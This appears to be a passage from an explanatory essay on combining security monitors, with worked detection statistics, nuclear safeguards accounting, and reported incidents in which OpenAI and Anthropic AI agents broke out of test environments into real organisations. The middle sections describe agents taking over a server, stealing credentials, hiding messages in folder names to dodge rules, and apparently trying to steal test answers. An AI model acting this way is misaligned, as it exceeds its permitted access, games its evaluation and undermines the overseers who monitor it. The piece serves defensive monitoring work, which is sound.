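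Shared blind spots also lower the average detection rate when the methods work in parallel, with reviewers also reading every case themselves so that either method can discover the attack. The rate would be 80% if the methods' mistakes were independent. With the shared weakness, it is 71% overall and only 44% for disguised attacks.

Methods can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment. OpenAI's technical report on an intrusion by its own AI agents in July 2026 recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", but independence is hard to achieve. On 19 July, for example, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An attacker who can use such credentials to interfere with the sensors may be able to disable several alarms at once, however different they are.

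### Inspecting events that set off no alarm

Operators have a good reason to put the alarm first. If a service handles two million requests a day and a classifier flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, reviewers have to judge about 2,000 false flags a day, which takes 33 hours at one minute each. If the classifier runs only on days when the total crosses the alarm's threshold, reviewers have hardly any work.

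The price is that nobody inspects an attack that leaves the total below the threshold. Some events therefore have to reach the classifier without an alarm. Let a be the alarm's detection rate and s the probability that an attack reaches the classifier by another route. If everything is independent, the detection rate of the whole process is:

(a + (1 − a) × s) × 0.6 × 0.5

If the threshold alarm has a 3% chance of firing on an attack that consists of a single request, also sending a random 10% of all requests to the classifier raises the detection rate for that attack from 0.9% to 3.8%. This produces about 200 false flags a day, compared with 2,000 if the classifier checked every request.

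Random selection works better on larger attacks. A 1% sample includes at least one request from a 50-request attack 39% of the time. The detection rate is then about 12%, provided the classifier and the reviewer judge one request as well as they judge the whole attack.

The operator can also run a quick content check on every event and a slower one on any that look suspicious, as Anthropic's newest constitutional classifiers do. The checks still run in series, so the slower one can catch only what the quick one passes on, but the quick check responds to content rather than volume.

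Operators can also set tripwires. For example, they might leave a fake password in a file and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, false alarms should be rare, and a single attempt is enough for detection. But a tripwire catches only attackers who touch it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long had to combine methods. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. In a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the accounting error can be much larger than that.

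The accounts work like a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and measurement error gives the annual accounting result a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. For a false-alarm rate of 5% a year, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kilograms. If someone removes 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to 6.1%. The thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before the accounts had a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

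Closing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. With about 667 kilograms passing through each month, an error of 1% is 6.7 kilograms, and the accounts detect a removal of 22 kilograms 95% of the time. But the 5% false-alarm rate now applies each month, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A thief who takes two thirds of a kilogram each month still raises the monthly chance of an alarm from 5% to only 6.1%.

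Adding up the months recovers some of the evidence if the monthly errors are independent, because the standard deviation for the year is then about 23 kilograms. If one badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every month, the standard deviation would be 80 kilograms again.

Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, regardless of how much they took, and a camera can record movement in a storeroom that should be empty. They also visit the plant, take their own samples and compare the pipework with the design they received. Inspectors can do all of this before the accounts show a loss, and a badly calibrated scale does not affect a seal or a camera.

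Seals and cameras, in turn, protect only the routes that somebody thought of. The accounts can reveal a large theft by any route, which is a reason to keep the statistic even though it cannot detect smaller thefts that still matter.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion that OpenAI's report describes began during a test of how well two of OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The models had some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. Agents running them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

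Hugging Face itself detected the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion.

Combining signals can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If three signals are independent and each is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000. But if a routine software update tends to set off all three at once, they may provide little more evidence than one signal would.

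One success does not show how often such a system works, and the account comes from the company that runs it. Hugging Face also says the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the alerts were slower before.

OpenAI had received three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a fourth came three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion:

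| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages through a shared software server and reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was probing many network ports | Staff traced this to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
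| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared server, which the agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and blocked the routes they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alarms on 27 June and 5 July worked, and the staff who investigated found the agents. The failure was in human judgement, since nobody concluded that the tests had to stop until the agents were under control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings as ones that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The alert of 5 July also shows the limits of measuring volume. It came nine days after agents first took administrator control of the server, when heavy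 activity had already caused the server to fail.

OpenAI now expects reviewers to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is false. Previously, a reviewer who was unsure could let an attack continue. The new rule reduces that risk but may interrupt harmless research.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which software examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a novel one. There is also no outside check of the earlier warnings. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI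 asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

### How the two companies found the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had records that the other lacked, and the matching credentials connected the two sets of records.

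Hugging Face staff used language-model agents to help work out what the attackers had done. The agents analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

In a summary of its later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters (reprinted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). At five minutes per action, a person would need almost 1,500 hours to review them all. The models also deciphered most of the encrypted material the attackers had sent.

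The analysis depended on records that Hugging Face might never have had. Some of the logs came from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved them while stopping the intrusion. The total of 17,600 actions includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models on other companies' servers, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

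### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic found similar incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

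The earliest incident was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything before Anthropic told them. Of the four organisations in these two cases, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed the break-in on its own, but four is far too few to estimate how often victims do.

A random audit would probably have missed these runs. If people had read 3,000 of the 141,006 runs, they would have had a 12% chance of finding at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. A targeted search was much more efficient because Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

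Simple statistics might have helped with one of the incidents, in which the model scanned about 9,000 targets. A count of internet connections would probably have shown the scan, and the threshold could be zero in a test that is supposed to be offline. Anthropic says that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In another of the incidents, inspection gave the attacker a way in. Claude published a malicious software package, which the package registry's security systems removed after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 machines, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. A machine that opens suspicious content needs to be isolated from everything valuable.

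### From a discovery to a new rule

Once someone has discovered an attack, the operator can use it to improve the automated monitors:

1. Save the records of the attack before routine deletion removes them.
2. Work out what distinguishes them from innocent activity.
3. Turn the difference into a signature, new training examples for the classifier, or a new statistic.
4. Test the change on the attack and on a large sample of innocent records to estimate its detection and false-alarm rates.
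5. Search old records for earlier cases.
6. Put the new rule into operation, and keep checking how often it goes off.

Anthropic's review is an example of step 5, with a discovery at one company prompting a search at another. If a reviewer found one of the 200 daily requests that return other customers' records, the operator could start counting responses that contain another customer's record. That count should normally be zero, so even one case would stand out.

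Until the new rule is working, the attack continues. If the existing methods have a probability p of discovering it each day, and the operator then needs F days to stop it, the average period of exposure is:

1/p + F

Suppose the operator needs five days to respond after discovering an attack. If detection starts with the alarm and has a 0.9% chance of finding the attack each day, exposure averages 116 days, or about 23,200 harmful requests. If the classifier reads everything and the daily chance is 30%, exposure averages 8.3 days, or about 1,700 requests. Most of that shorter exposure comes after discovery, so the operator would then gain more from a quicker response than from a better classifier.

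These averages assume that the chance of detection each day is independent of the days before. If the attacker sends the same kind of request every day, a classifier that misses it on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too. A detection rate of 30% may then mean that the operator quickly finds three in ten attacks and never finds the rest.

A new rule can also be too narrow. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared server and blocked the routes the agents had used. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it. They had previously exchanged messages in files, but now they put them in folder names, where a rule that searched files for messages would not have found them.

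Rules based on more general behaviour may stay useful for longer. Elastic says its rules already covered the types of behaviour seen at Hugging Face, such as credential theft and movement between systems. Elastic sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and it made the comparison after the details were public. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the attacker's speed and independence as new and its moves as familiar. An attack can therefore be novel in some respects and still trigger existing rules.

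### Limiting harm without detection

An operator can reduce the harm from an attack that no monitor notices, usually by giving each person or program only the access it needs. This principle is called least privilege.

In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a machine in the company's production system. The credentials let it read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. This limited the damage without anyone having to notice the agent. Other agents found credentials with much broader access and got much further.

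OpenAI's shared server shows the opposite. Many of the company's research programs used the same credential for the server, and agents used it to get administrator access. OpenAI removed the credential from new research programs after the outage.

Credentials should also expire quickly. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's server that were valid for a year. If such tokens expired after an hour, a thief would have to keep stealing new ones, and each theft would be another chance for monitoring to detect the attack.

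Operators can also limit how much information a service gives out. Suppose the service returns at most 50 customer records a day through the kind of request that the attacker is misusing. If the daily chance of discovery stays the same, the expected exposure falls by three quarters:

| Daily chance of discovery | No limit, 200 harmful requests a day | Limit of 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 23,200 requests | 5,800 requests |
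| 30% | 1,700 requests | 420 requests |

A limit of 50 records a day is also a fixed threshold, and an attacker can learn where it is. Unlike an alarm, it doesn't have to distinguish attacks from innocent activity. An attacker who stays within the limit can take no more than that, whereas one who stays just below an alarm's threshold may be able to do unlimited harm over time, or great harm with a single request.

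The limit has to apply to the whole service. If each account has its own limit of 50 records a day, an attacker with 100 accounts can get 5,000. But a limit on the whole service lets one attacker use up the allowance and block everyone else, and even without an attack, legitimate customers may need more than 50 records in a day. Deleting information that nobody needs avoids the problem for that information, because an attacker cannot copy records the service no longer holds.
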